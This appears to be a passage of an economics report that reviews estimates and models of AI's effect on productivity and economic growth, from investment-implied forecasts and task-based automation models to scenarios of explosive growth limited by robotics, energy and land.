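AI still accounts for a small share of all spending. The analyst Azeem Azhar, who tried to remove double counting, estimates that customers have paid more than $100 billion for AI (Excess Returns, *Full Transcript*). Even if Americans alone had spent $100 billion, that would be only about 0.3% of US GDP.

Investment is much larger. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. This spending was 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026, above the 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s. The totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They also reflect what the companies hope to sell, which may differ from what customers eventually buy.

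The cost-share test suggests that an input is a substitute if its share rises while its price falls. For AI, Menlo Ventures' figures and a price that falls five- to tenfold a year imply an elasticity of substitution of about 1.8 to 2.1. But the same calculation gives about 2.1 for steam engines between 1760 and 1910, when their share of income rose mainly because mills and mines began using steam for the first time. Computers' share also rose at first, so the early rise in AI's share is only weak evidence that AI is a substitute.

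The test will be more informative once most firms use AI heavily. If AI's share of spending keeps rising after that while its price falls, substitution becomes the more likely explanation. Light's share of spending peaked around 1900, and computers' share took about 50 years to peak. AI's share might peak sooner because its price is falling faster, but a few years of data are not enough to tell.

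### What AI investment implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter estimate how productive investors expect AI to become. They assume that companies invest only as much as they expect to be worthwhile, and work backwards from the size of the investment boom.

1. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and this spending merely replaced what wore out, they owned $620 billion of capital.
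2. They are on course to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.
3. If productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor *m*, the most profitable amount of capital rises by the same factor. Four years of spending must then cover a year of wear on the old capital, the expansion itself and three years of wear on the larger stock: 620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*].
4. Setting this equal to 2,452 gives *m* = 2.7.

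The AI sector produced about 3.1% of US output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. For the higher forecasts, Wachter and Wachter also assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and did not derive it from the investment data.

The last two columns of the table apply the formula for a large fall in price, treating the whole rise in productivity as a price cut for an input with a 3.1% share.

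| Jumps by 2030 | Assumed probability | AI-sector productivity | Extra GDP by 2030 | Formula, σ = 1 | Formula, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.7 times | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 7.2 times | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 19.5 times | 58% | 10% | 4% |

The two methods differ so much because Wachter and Wachter value all the additional AI output at its original price, which in effect assumes that AI never becomes less valuable as it becomes abundant. They acknowledge that AI and the physical economy may be complements, but treat this as part of the uncertainty about whether more jumps will arrive. Even their highest forecast adds only about 8 percentage points to annual growth, which is far from explosive.

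Companies investing in AI must expect the cost-share test to show its share of spending rising as it becomes cheaper, through substitution or new uses. If AI were a complement with a fixed set of uses, its share would shrink as its price fell, and companies would have little reason to build so much.

Wachter and Wachter stress that their method measures what managers believe, which may be wrong, and that it fails if the companies as a group are destroying value. Each might be spending heavily in the hope of winning a market that can support only one or two of them. Applied to one company at a time, the method gives a jump of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, which shows how much the companies' bets differ. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that the boom is a bubble near its peak, citing cash shortages at AI firms, a developing price war and disappointing effects on productivity.

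The estimate could also be too low. American railway companies received only a small part of the benefit their lines created, so an estimate of the railways' value based on investors' expected returns would have been far too low.

A fall in share prices would hardly change Wachter and Wachter's forecasts. They use share prices only to estimate the annual chance of further jumps after 2030, and a 10% fall in the whole market would reduce that estimate from 4.1% to 4.0%. They assume that shareholders require a return of about 8% and receive only about 1% in dividends, so the remaining 7% must come from growth at almost any share price.

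A cut in investment would matter more. No company had given an official spending forecast for 2027, so the $1,090 billion that Wachter and Wachter use for that year is their own estimate. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the implied jump in productivity would fall from 2.7 to 2.4, and the extra GDP from 5% to about 4%. If spending dropped back to its 2025 level, the jump would be 2.0 and the extra GDP about 3%. In April 2026 Meta was still raising its plans, with both ends of its forecast for the year up by $10 billion.

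### Measured effects on work and output

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists productivity gains from studies of particular tasks: 50% for marketing output, 26% for software development and 14% to 15% for customer support. Gains were smaller in work that needs deeper reasoning.

Even a large productivity gain in software would add little to GDP. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so by Hulten's rule, a 26% rise in productivity there would add about 0.5%. AI would have to raise output in many other industries to have a larger effect.

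AI is already widely used, though often in only part of a business. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI, and that 70% use generative AI, which produces text or images, in at least one part of the business. Few had deployed agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. About 53% of the general population adopted generative AI within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet, but in the United States the figure was only 28%.

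If David's argument about electric motors also applies to AI, the largest gains would come after about half of potential users have adopted it. Firms may still be on the early, falling part of the J-curve. Stanford HAI calls the evidence for the whole economy early and mixed. Wachter and Wachter find the AI boom in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

Building data centres adds to GDP directly. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US GDP in the year to the end of 2025. This estimate measures spending on the technology and gives little indication of how much workers produce with it.

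GDP also leaves out much of what consumers gain, as it did with light. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to Americans beyond what they paid for it, or about 0.5% of US GDP. The estimate for the previous year was $112 billion. Most of the tools were free or nearly free.

### Whole jobs

In most productivity studies, a person uses AI for part of a job and does the rest. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and co-authors introduced in October 2025, tests whether AI can do the whole job. AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, and an agent succeeds if reviewers judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent tested then succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result predates today's leading models, so it is weak evidence of what they can do.

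A high score would mean that machine cognition can replace a worker's time, not just make it more productive. If an agent finishes only 90% of a project, the client still needs a freelancer. Scores can therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once agents can finish whole projects.

The sample of projects favours AI because freelancers can do them remotely and deliver a finished file, whereas many jobs involve physical work, long relationships with customers or responsibility for what happens afterwards. Even a high score would not show that cheap cognition can replace land, energy or laboratory time. The index also measures quality but not the client's cost of checking the work. A client who can't tell in advance which projects will fail must still have someone inspect each result and redo the failures.

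## Forecasts that extend the record of past automation

Economists who treat AI as the next stage of automation mostly forecast modest gains. Their estimates for the next decade range from less than 0.1 to about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. In one model, US growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, but it reaches nearly 10% by 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. The difference depends largely on how quickly machines take over tasks from people, which is hard to measure even for the past.

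### Share of tasks times cost saving

The simplest forecasts apply Hulten's rule to AI, multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024 that use this formula and reach very different results.

Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66% over ten years. He expected firms to use AI profitably for about 4.6% of tasks, measured by value, and to cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Liang (2026) points out in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* that American TFP has typically grown by 1% to 1.5% a year without AI.

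Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs. Using their own, they estimate that AI adds about 0.7 points a year, or roughly 7% over a decade. That result requires AI to affect many more tasks, because even making the 4.6% of the economy's tasks that Acemoglu counted completely free would add only 4.6% by this formula. A 30% saving on 23% of tasks, for example, would add 6.9%.

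These inputs go out of date quickly. *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of Jones's journal article (2026), cites tests by the research group METR. In June 2024, the best AI models had an even chance of completing a software project that takes a person about 11 minutes. By mid-2026, they had the same chance with a 12-hour project. Acemoglu's estimate of the task share is therefore probably too low, although progress in software may not carry over to other work.

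### Moving tasks from people to machines

*Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automation has added to American growth since 1950, then projects the process forward. The latest version came out in November, but the figures below come from the March draft unless another date is given.

In their model, as in Aghion and his co-authors' earlier work, production requires many tasks, all of them essential. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Within each task, however, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The list of tasks never changes, but people find new ways to do them. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

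Suppose a person does a task for $10 and a machine could do it for $12, but the machine's cost falls by 3.6% a year relative to the person's. The firm switches after about five years, when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. Twenty years after the switch, the machine does the task for about half of what a person would cost. The benefit of automation comes from these later years, as the machine's cost keeps falling relative to the person's.

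For the whole economy, this gives

growth of TFP = baseline growth + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

Baseline growth combines people's improvement at their tasks with everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it was at most −0.1% a year for US private business from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by 0.35 gives about 1.3 points, enough to account for all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP.

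Official statistics already subtract the effect of better education, which helps explain the finding that people hardly improved. Jones and Tonetti also suspect that, without a computer, a graduate today would be little better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate of 1950.

The table shows the gap for each industry they studied. Its last column gives the share of TFP growth that would have disappeared without further automation after 1950 (for private business and farming) or 1987 (for the other industries).

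| Industry | TFP growth (% a year) | Machines' lead over people (points a year) | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |

*The last two columns are lower bounds.*

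The 87% loss for private business comes from capital's shrinking share of income. If machines had done only their 1950 tasks, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42%. With so small a share, further improvement in the machines would have added almost nothing to growth. The losses in most other industries look smaller partly because they had only 30 years to build up.

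The answer also depends on the elasticity σ. The loss for private business is 57% when σ is 0.1 and 134% when σ is 0.5. In the second case, productivity would have fallen.

The share of growth due to automation depends on how automation is defined, so none of these percentages is definitive. If automation means only the moment when a firm switches from a person to a machine, the share is zero. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the share at around half.

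### Asking ChatGPT about automation

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT because they had no data on which tasks machines had taken over, and having a team of assistants search the literature would have taken a lot of work.

ChatGPT first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens. Each task had to have existed in 1950 and be something people could do in principle. ChatGPT then estimated what percentage of each task machines performed in each decade. Averaging across tasks, machines did about 33% of the work of private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. People therefore lost an average of 1.7% of their remaining tasks to machines each year.

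The estimate of machines' lead over people depends heavily on this rate.

1. The productivity of labour, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Part of that growth came from automation itself. When machines take over some tasks, the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, this contributes 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 2.4 points.
3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves baseline growth of −0.1%.
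4. Machines must then account for the remaining 1.3 points of TFP growth. Dividing by capital's share of 0.35 gives a lead of about 3.6 points, using unrounded data.

If machines took over tasks half as fast, the second step would contribute 1.2 points and baseline growth would be 1.1%. That would explain nearly all TFP growth by itself, so machines' lead would shrink to 0.1 points. The loss from stopping automation in 1950 could then be as little as 3%, instead of 87%.

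An error that large seems quite possible. There may be no good record of whether machines did 35% or 70% of the work of fitting windscreens in 1967, and ChatGPT had to answer thousands of questions like that. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the measure the key "weak link" in their results. In that draft, they put machines' lead at 5 points or more and found that stopping automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors but not a consistent tendency to overstate what machines did.

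For their estimate, Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines first take over tasks at which people are relatively unproductive. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, and poorly at tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects. The assumption is plausible and testable.

### What if cognitive work became free?

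Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

For software, this gives Jones's gain of about 2% if σ is 0.5, but only 0.9% if σ is 0.3. If half of labour's income, or about a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work, making all such work free would raise output by only 19% if σ is 0.3, because the rest of the economy would still limit output.

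Conversable Economist also reports a 19% gain from Jones's journal article, but that figure is based on cognitive labour making up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor attributes to a later version of the model.

These gains are small partly because the formula holds the inputs to every other task fixed, as if the accountants and programmers whom AI replaces stopped working. If they and the resources they used could move to the remaining tasks, those tasks would receive 1/(1−*s*) times as many inputs as before. The exponent would then become 1/(1−σ), as in the general formula for a large fall in price, and the gain from free cognitive work would rise from 19% to 78%. The 78% and the other figures in the last column of the table are this report's calculations, not Jones and Tonetti's results.

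| Work that becomes free | σ | Gain if other inputs stay fixed | Gain if released inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The 78% is too high for the first few years. The calculation assumes that former programmers would be as good at nursing or wiring houses as the people who do those jobs now, and that machinery could shift between tasks as easily as workers could. If workers move but the amount of machinery in other tasks stays fixed, the same method gives about 48%. Some workers would also retire or take years to retrain.

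Spread over 20 years, a 19% gain adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and a 78% gain adds just under 3. Growth of 5% a year would be extraordinary for the United States but far from explosive. The model produces explosive growth only if machines also take over physical work or make invention much faster.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti's main forecasts come from a model in which invention can also be automated. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. Research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. As this happens, workers move to the remaining tasks, so the simulations avoid the main limitation of the 19% figure.

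One simulation assumes that AI continues the general pattern of automation since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In this simulation, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. In slides from May, Jones called this case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raised the projected growth rate for 2040 to 13%.

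The dates in the fast simulation are already too early. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, but US GDP grew by only 2.2% in the year to the end of 2025. If AI is going to make the whole economy behave like the computer industry, the change is not yet visible in GDP.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. They chose that rate by judgement, because it is roughly consistent with the small baseline growth in their data. In the slow simulation, whether machines can do the last 3% makes no visible difference for 75 years.

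Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, a value above 1 eventually produces infinite income. Below 1, growth settles at

population growth × Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, so growth reaches 19% a year, though only in the very distant future. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%.

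Small errors in Φ therefore change the long-run forecast a lot, and Φ depends on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, halving the automation rate would reduce Φ to about 0.57. Long-run growth would then be about 1.3% a year, lower than today. The forecast that growth will speed up at all thus depends on a measure that its authors regard as provisional.

Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of both. In the translated article, Jones writes that economic growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. Anthropic approached him about a job after he finished the article, and he has been a paid employee there since the end of June 2026. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth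 of 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in that time.

### Is the model missing what is new about AI?

Coey finds the model reasonable as an account of past automation but doubts it will persuade AI optimists, because nothing in it is specific to AI. His criticisms are of the January draft. The March draft, which appeared 18 days after his post, contains no direct reply to them, though parts of it are relevant.

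One criticism of the model is that it assumes ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but inventors have a strong incentive to work on the weak links, the tasks that hold production back. If AI multiplies the number of inventors, they could work on those tasks first. Jones and Tonetti concede that research effort probably shifts as tasks become possible to automate. But inventors had the same incentive throughout the period the model is fitted to, so the historical rate of automation should already reflect it. For the criticism to change the forecast, AI would have to make inventors better at finding and removing weak links than they were before.

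Coey also questions whether the process of invention will stay the same. The model assumes

new ideas per year = constant × (research spending)^λ × (stock of ideas)^φ

Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research on how ideas become harder to find. With these values, when the stock of ideas doubles, the same research spending produces only a quarter as many new ones. Coey suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them choose better experiments. Even a small change could eventually make growth explosive. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 would lift Φ in the slow simulation from 0.95 to just above the threshold of 1, and raising it to −1 would lift Φ to about 1.4. But near the threshold the explosion would take a very long time, so modest changes would have little effect on growth in the next few decades.

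The model also does not distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. Jones and Tonetti's closest substitute is the fast simulation, but it speeds up every kind of machine together.

#### Digital workers

Coey proposes adding AI systems to the model as a third input, alongside people and machines. Companies could add more of these digital workers by investing in them, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. The extra workers would directly relieve the shortage of labour on the remaining tasks.

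Digital workers would matter most if they could do every task, and Jones and Tonetti's model already allows for that. In both simulations, growth becomes explosive when machines can do all tasks. Digital workers that can do only cognitive tasks would produce something closer to the one-time gain of 19% to 78%. Adding digital workers therefore changes the forecast mainly by changing which tasks people expect machines to do, and when.

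Coey's last objection is that people often use AI to do a task better rather than to hand it over. A nurse with a good diagnostic tool may get more done without being replaced. Jones and Tonetti would divide her job into smaller tasks, some of which the tool now performs. In their model, a better computer does not make people more productive at tasks they do entirely themselves, though it can raise their wages by making those tasks more valuable. The disagreement is partly about how to define a task, but if AI helps people improve at the hardest tasks by more than 0.5% a year, the weak links will hold growth back less than the model predicts.

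Other economists have built models in which growth explodes even though tasks are complements. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, treat data as an input that improves machines at their existing tasks, helps them take over new ones and never wears out. In their model, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if each additional piece of data is much less useful than the last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and others in which the same can happen if automation advances fast enough. These models show that explosive growth is possible despite weak links, but they do not measure the past pace of automation, as Jones and Tonetti do.

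#### When robots can do the rest

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model's logic but expects automation to come much sooner. The blog's forecast of at least 30% growth by 2040 depends on general-purpose robots matching a typical worker by about 2030. It argues that once human labour no longer limits production, it hardly matters how much labour's slow improvement would have held production back.

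Jones and Tonetti's data would not show such a change yet, because their series end between 2017 and 2023. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to others. METR's results show rapid progress on cognitive tasks, and the blog expects physical tasks to follow. It sees the remaining obstacles in robotics as mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

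Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some kinds of work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires.

In his slides, Jones gives reasons to expect a longer wait. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised a race for self-driving cars in 2005, and developing the cars has taken more than 20 years since then. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones says this is because reading scans is only one of their tasks.

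Both examples predate today's general-purpose AI, so they are better evidence of how long the last part of a job can take to automate than of what machines will be able to do by 2030. The forecast for robots is also uncertain, because METR tests software projects, which do not involve handling objects, and because companies would still have to manufacture enough robots to replace a large part of the workforce.

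Bayesian Investor accepts that people may go on caring for dementia patients, but thinks the economy can expand without such work. Building factories and power stations does not require it. But GDP includes whatever people pay for, and care would take up a growing share of spending because of Baumol's cost disease.

Even so, a permanent weak link could allow a long period of explosive growth. Suppose that work only people can do makes up 10% of GDP, that everything else becomes free, and that all workers move into the remaining jobs. Labour earns about 65% of income, so those jobs would have 6.5 times as much labour as before. With σ = 0.3, output could rise about 17-fold before reaching its limit, enough for 11 years of growth at 30% a year. But more than four-fifths of the workforce, measured by pay, would have to change jobs within those 11 years.

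## The case that cognition will break the historical pattern

Cheap light, steam and computing changed how people worked, but most work still needed people. Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to be different. If AI and robots could do every job, companies could add workers by investing, just as they now add trucks and buildings. In models of such an economy, output can grow by 18% or even 30% a year, but only with very high saving or with cheap machine workers that need little other equipment. If people still had to do 5% of the work, growth could be explosive for well over a decade before it slowed. By July 2026, US output growth had not sped up.

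### Expanding the workforce by investing

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, starts from the idea of an accumulable input, one that grows when output grows. Capital is accumulable because a richer economy can invest more, but labour is not, at least in rich countries, where birth rates have fallen since about 1880 as incomes have risen. A mill owner who bought a second steam engine still needed people to tend the extra looms.

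If labour is fixed, capital earns 35% of income and the elasticity of substitution between the two is one, then doubling capital raises output by only about 27%. Capital accumulates faster than output grows, and more and more investment goes to replacing worn-out machines until, without better technology, growth stops.

If machines can do every task, doubling the machines doubles output, because the new machines include weavers as well as looms. Growth then follows a simple rule:

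growth of output = (saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio) − depreciation rate

The capital-output ratio is the value of all machines and buildings divided by a year's output. An economy that saves 20% of its income and has a ratio of 4 grows by 5% a year before depreciation. If machines become cheap enough to bring the ratio down to 1, the same economy grows by 20%. It can keep growing at that rate until something other than labour runs short.

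Labour's share of US business income, about 65%, also sets this case apart from lighting and stationary steam engines, whose shares peaked at around 2%. With an elasticity of one, a tenfold fall in the price of an input with a 2% share would raise output by 5%, while a tenfold increase in the supply of labour would multiply output about 4.5 times.

### What machine workers would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how cheap machine workers would have to be. Their model economy starts with 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, like the United States. Investors can buy machine workers, each as productive as an average person, and technology never improves. Output grows by at least 30% a year if

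cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu arrived at almost exactly that cost by pricing enough AI chips to match the human brain, which they assumed performs 10^15 operations a second. But the brain's speed is very uncertain. If it is ten times what they assumed, a machine worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of computing hardware halves roughly every two and a half years, so cheaper chips could bring the cost back down to $15,000 in about eight years.

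The table extends the calculation to other costs and to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between workers and other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu assume an elasticity of one.

| Cost of a machine worker | Capital-output ratio, σ = 1 | Annual growth, σ = 1 | Annual growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 6% | 5% |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 13% | 8% |
| $15,000 | 0.67 | 30% | 11% |
| $5,000 | 0.31 | 65% | 13% |
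| Free | 0 | no limit | 18% |

*Growth before depreciation, with a saving rate of 20%.*

The elasticity between capital and labour matters so much because, when it is one, investors can respond to cheap machine workers by giving each of them very little to work with. To grow fastest when a machine worker costs $15,000, the economy would give each one about $6,400 of other capital, compared with about $424,000 for an American worker now. A machine that writes software might manage with that, but one that makes steel could not. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity. At 0.5, growth stays below 30% even if machine workers are free, unless people save more or technology improves.

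Depreciation reduces growth further. If machine workers lose a quarter of their value each year and other capital loses 5%, the 30% growth rate in the table falls to about 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that rapid depreciation could require a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that machines take over every task within either five or 20 years. Growth then settles at 18% a year, compared with about 2% in their business-as-usual scenario. The capital-output ratio is 2 and depreciation is 10%, so their formulas imply that households save 56% of output. If households saved 20%, investment would only replace worn-out capital, and output would not grow. The 18% growth rate therefore depends on households saving far more than 20%, which they might do when returns are high.

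None of these calculations includes invention, which could raise growth considerably. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a model in which part of output pays for research. Using estimates of how fast ideas have become harder to find, they calculate that growth keeps accelerating if doubling the inputs that investment can expand raises output by more than about 60%. In theory, doubling every physical input should double output, so the actual increase could fall well short of that and growth would still accelerate.

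Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a loop in which spending on chips and research produces more capable AI, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. The model assumes that very rapid expansion is costly, as building chip factories quickly would be. It leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which makes its growth forecasts too low. It also treats physical and mental tasks alike, which probably makes automation look too easy.

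### Ten thousand years of accelerating growth

For most of history, labour could be accumulated too. More food allowed the population to grow, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output again. An idea can serve any number of farmers at once, unlike a plough. Doubling the number of people and tools would therefore double output even with the old ideas, and the new ideas would raise it further.

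World output seems to have grown as this account predicts. Davidson reports that its growth rate first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a simple extrapolation puts 30% growth decades away. David Roodman fitted a model of this kind to data going back to 10,000 BCE, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth was 2043.

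Robin Hanson made a similar forecast in 2001 without relying on ancient history. In his model, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, once machines can do most jobs, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers improve.

Michael Kremer looked for evidence that larger populations produce more ideas. He compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120. However, Davidson notes that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals for farming, which could explain part of the match.

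The early figures for world output are also highly uncertain. They fit a smooth acceleration, but they also fit a single gradual rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which would give no reason to expect another. Growth rose faster in that period than Roodman's model predicts.

The model also predicts much faster growth since 1960 than actually occurred. Davidson explains that the old feedback broke when birth rates fell, because higher output then raised incomes instead of population. Machine workers would restore that feedback. The timing fits this explanation, but ideas may have become so much harder to find that growth would have stopped accelerating anyway. Davidson thinks this is less likely.

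The long record is good evidence that growth rates can rise tenfold, since they have done so before, but it is little help in predicting when this might happen again. The date of 2043 comes from a curve that stopped fitting the data decades ago, and growth will return to that curve only if machines can replace workers.

### Why automating 95% and 100% of work differ so much

Suppose people must do a fraction *f* of all work, measured by spending, and everything else becomes free. Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives the same result as the earlier calculation for free cognitive work when released inputs can move. Output is multiplied by

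(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ))

The table uses an elasticity of one-third between tasks, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic.

| Work that only people can do | Output multiplied by | Years to get there at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 32 | 13 |
| 5% | 89 | 17 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 26 |
| None | no limit | – |

When machines do 95% of tasks, the other 5% get 20 times as many inputs as before. After that, output can grow only as fast as the population grows or people get better at the remaining tasks. This is why growth eventually fell to 0.5% a year in Jones and Tonetti's simulations when people kept 3% of tasks. But when machines do every task, more investment always produces more output.

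The two cases could look the same for 17 years, so the last 5% of tasks should matter little in a forecast of growth to 2040, but a forecast for the next century has to account for them.

The same formula implies that most of the gain comes late. If machines take over 1% of today's work every year and σ is 0.3, output grows by 1.4% in the first year, by 2.9% in the year when the human share falls from 50% to 49%, and by 30% in the year when it falls from 6% to 5%. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore not rule out very rapid growth at the end.

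These multiples are upper limits. They assume that machines supply unlimited amounts of the automated work, but those machines have to be built first. Korinek and Suh show that if the available capital can do only as much work as the existing workforce, automating every task doubles output. With ten times as much capital, output rises elevenfold. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million machine workers, fewer than there are workers in the US.

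If workers can move to the remaining tasks but buildings and equipment cannot, the gains are about a third smaller.

People might keep a large share of the work because AI is unreliable. If people have to supervise it in a quarter of all tasks, output could rise at most eightfold. Over 20 years, that is growth of 11% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive by the usual definition.

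### Physical work and the cost of robots

The $15,000 machine worker consists only of computer chips. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2015 estimate that an industrial spot-welding robot cost about $100,000. Growth in their model would fall from 30% to about 7% if every machine worker needed a body at that price, or to about 11% if half of them did.

Mass production would probably make robots much cheaper. A robot could also work day and night, replacing about four people who each work 40 hours a week. Spreading the cost of the robot and its chips across those four jobs would bring growth back to about 20%. But robots wear out, and a general-purpose robot that can handle unfamiliar objects may cost more than one that repeats the same weld.

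Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow progress in robotics one of the better arguments against explosive growth. They still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth, because they expect full automation within 40 years of AI's first noticeable economic effects. If output rose a hundredfold over 40 years, growth would average only 12% a year, but it could be much faster towards the end.

By mid-2026, robots had not replaced enough factory workers for the effect to show clearly in economic data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, tracks how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the product's whole supply chain. If machines could build more machines without human help, this share would approach 100%. For electronics it was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry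 was below its level earlier this century. The measure would miss robots that companies were still testing, so it is better evidence of how much robots are used than of what they can do.

### Energy, land and materials

An economy with unlimited workers would still need energy and space. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold. Towns and cities cover only about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if efficiency never improved, they think output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching these limits. At 30% annual growth, that would take less than 18 years.

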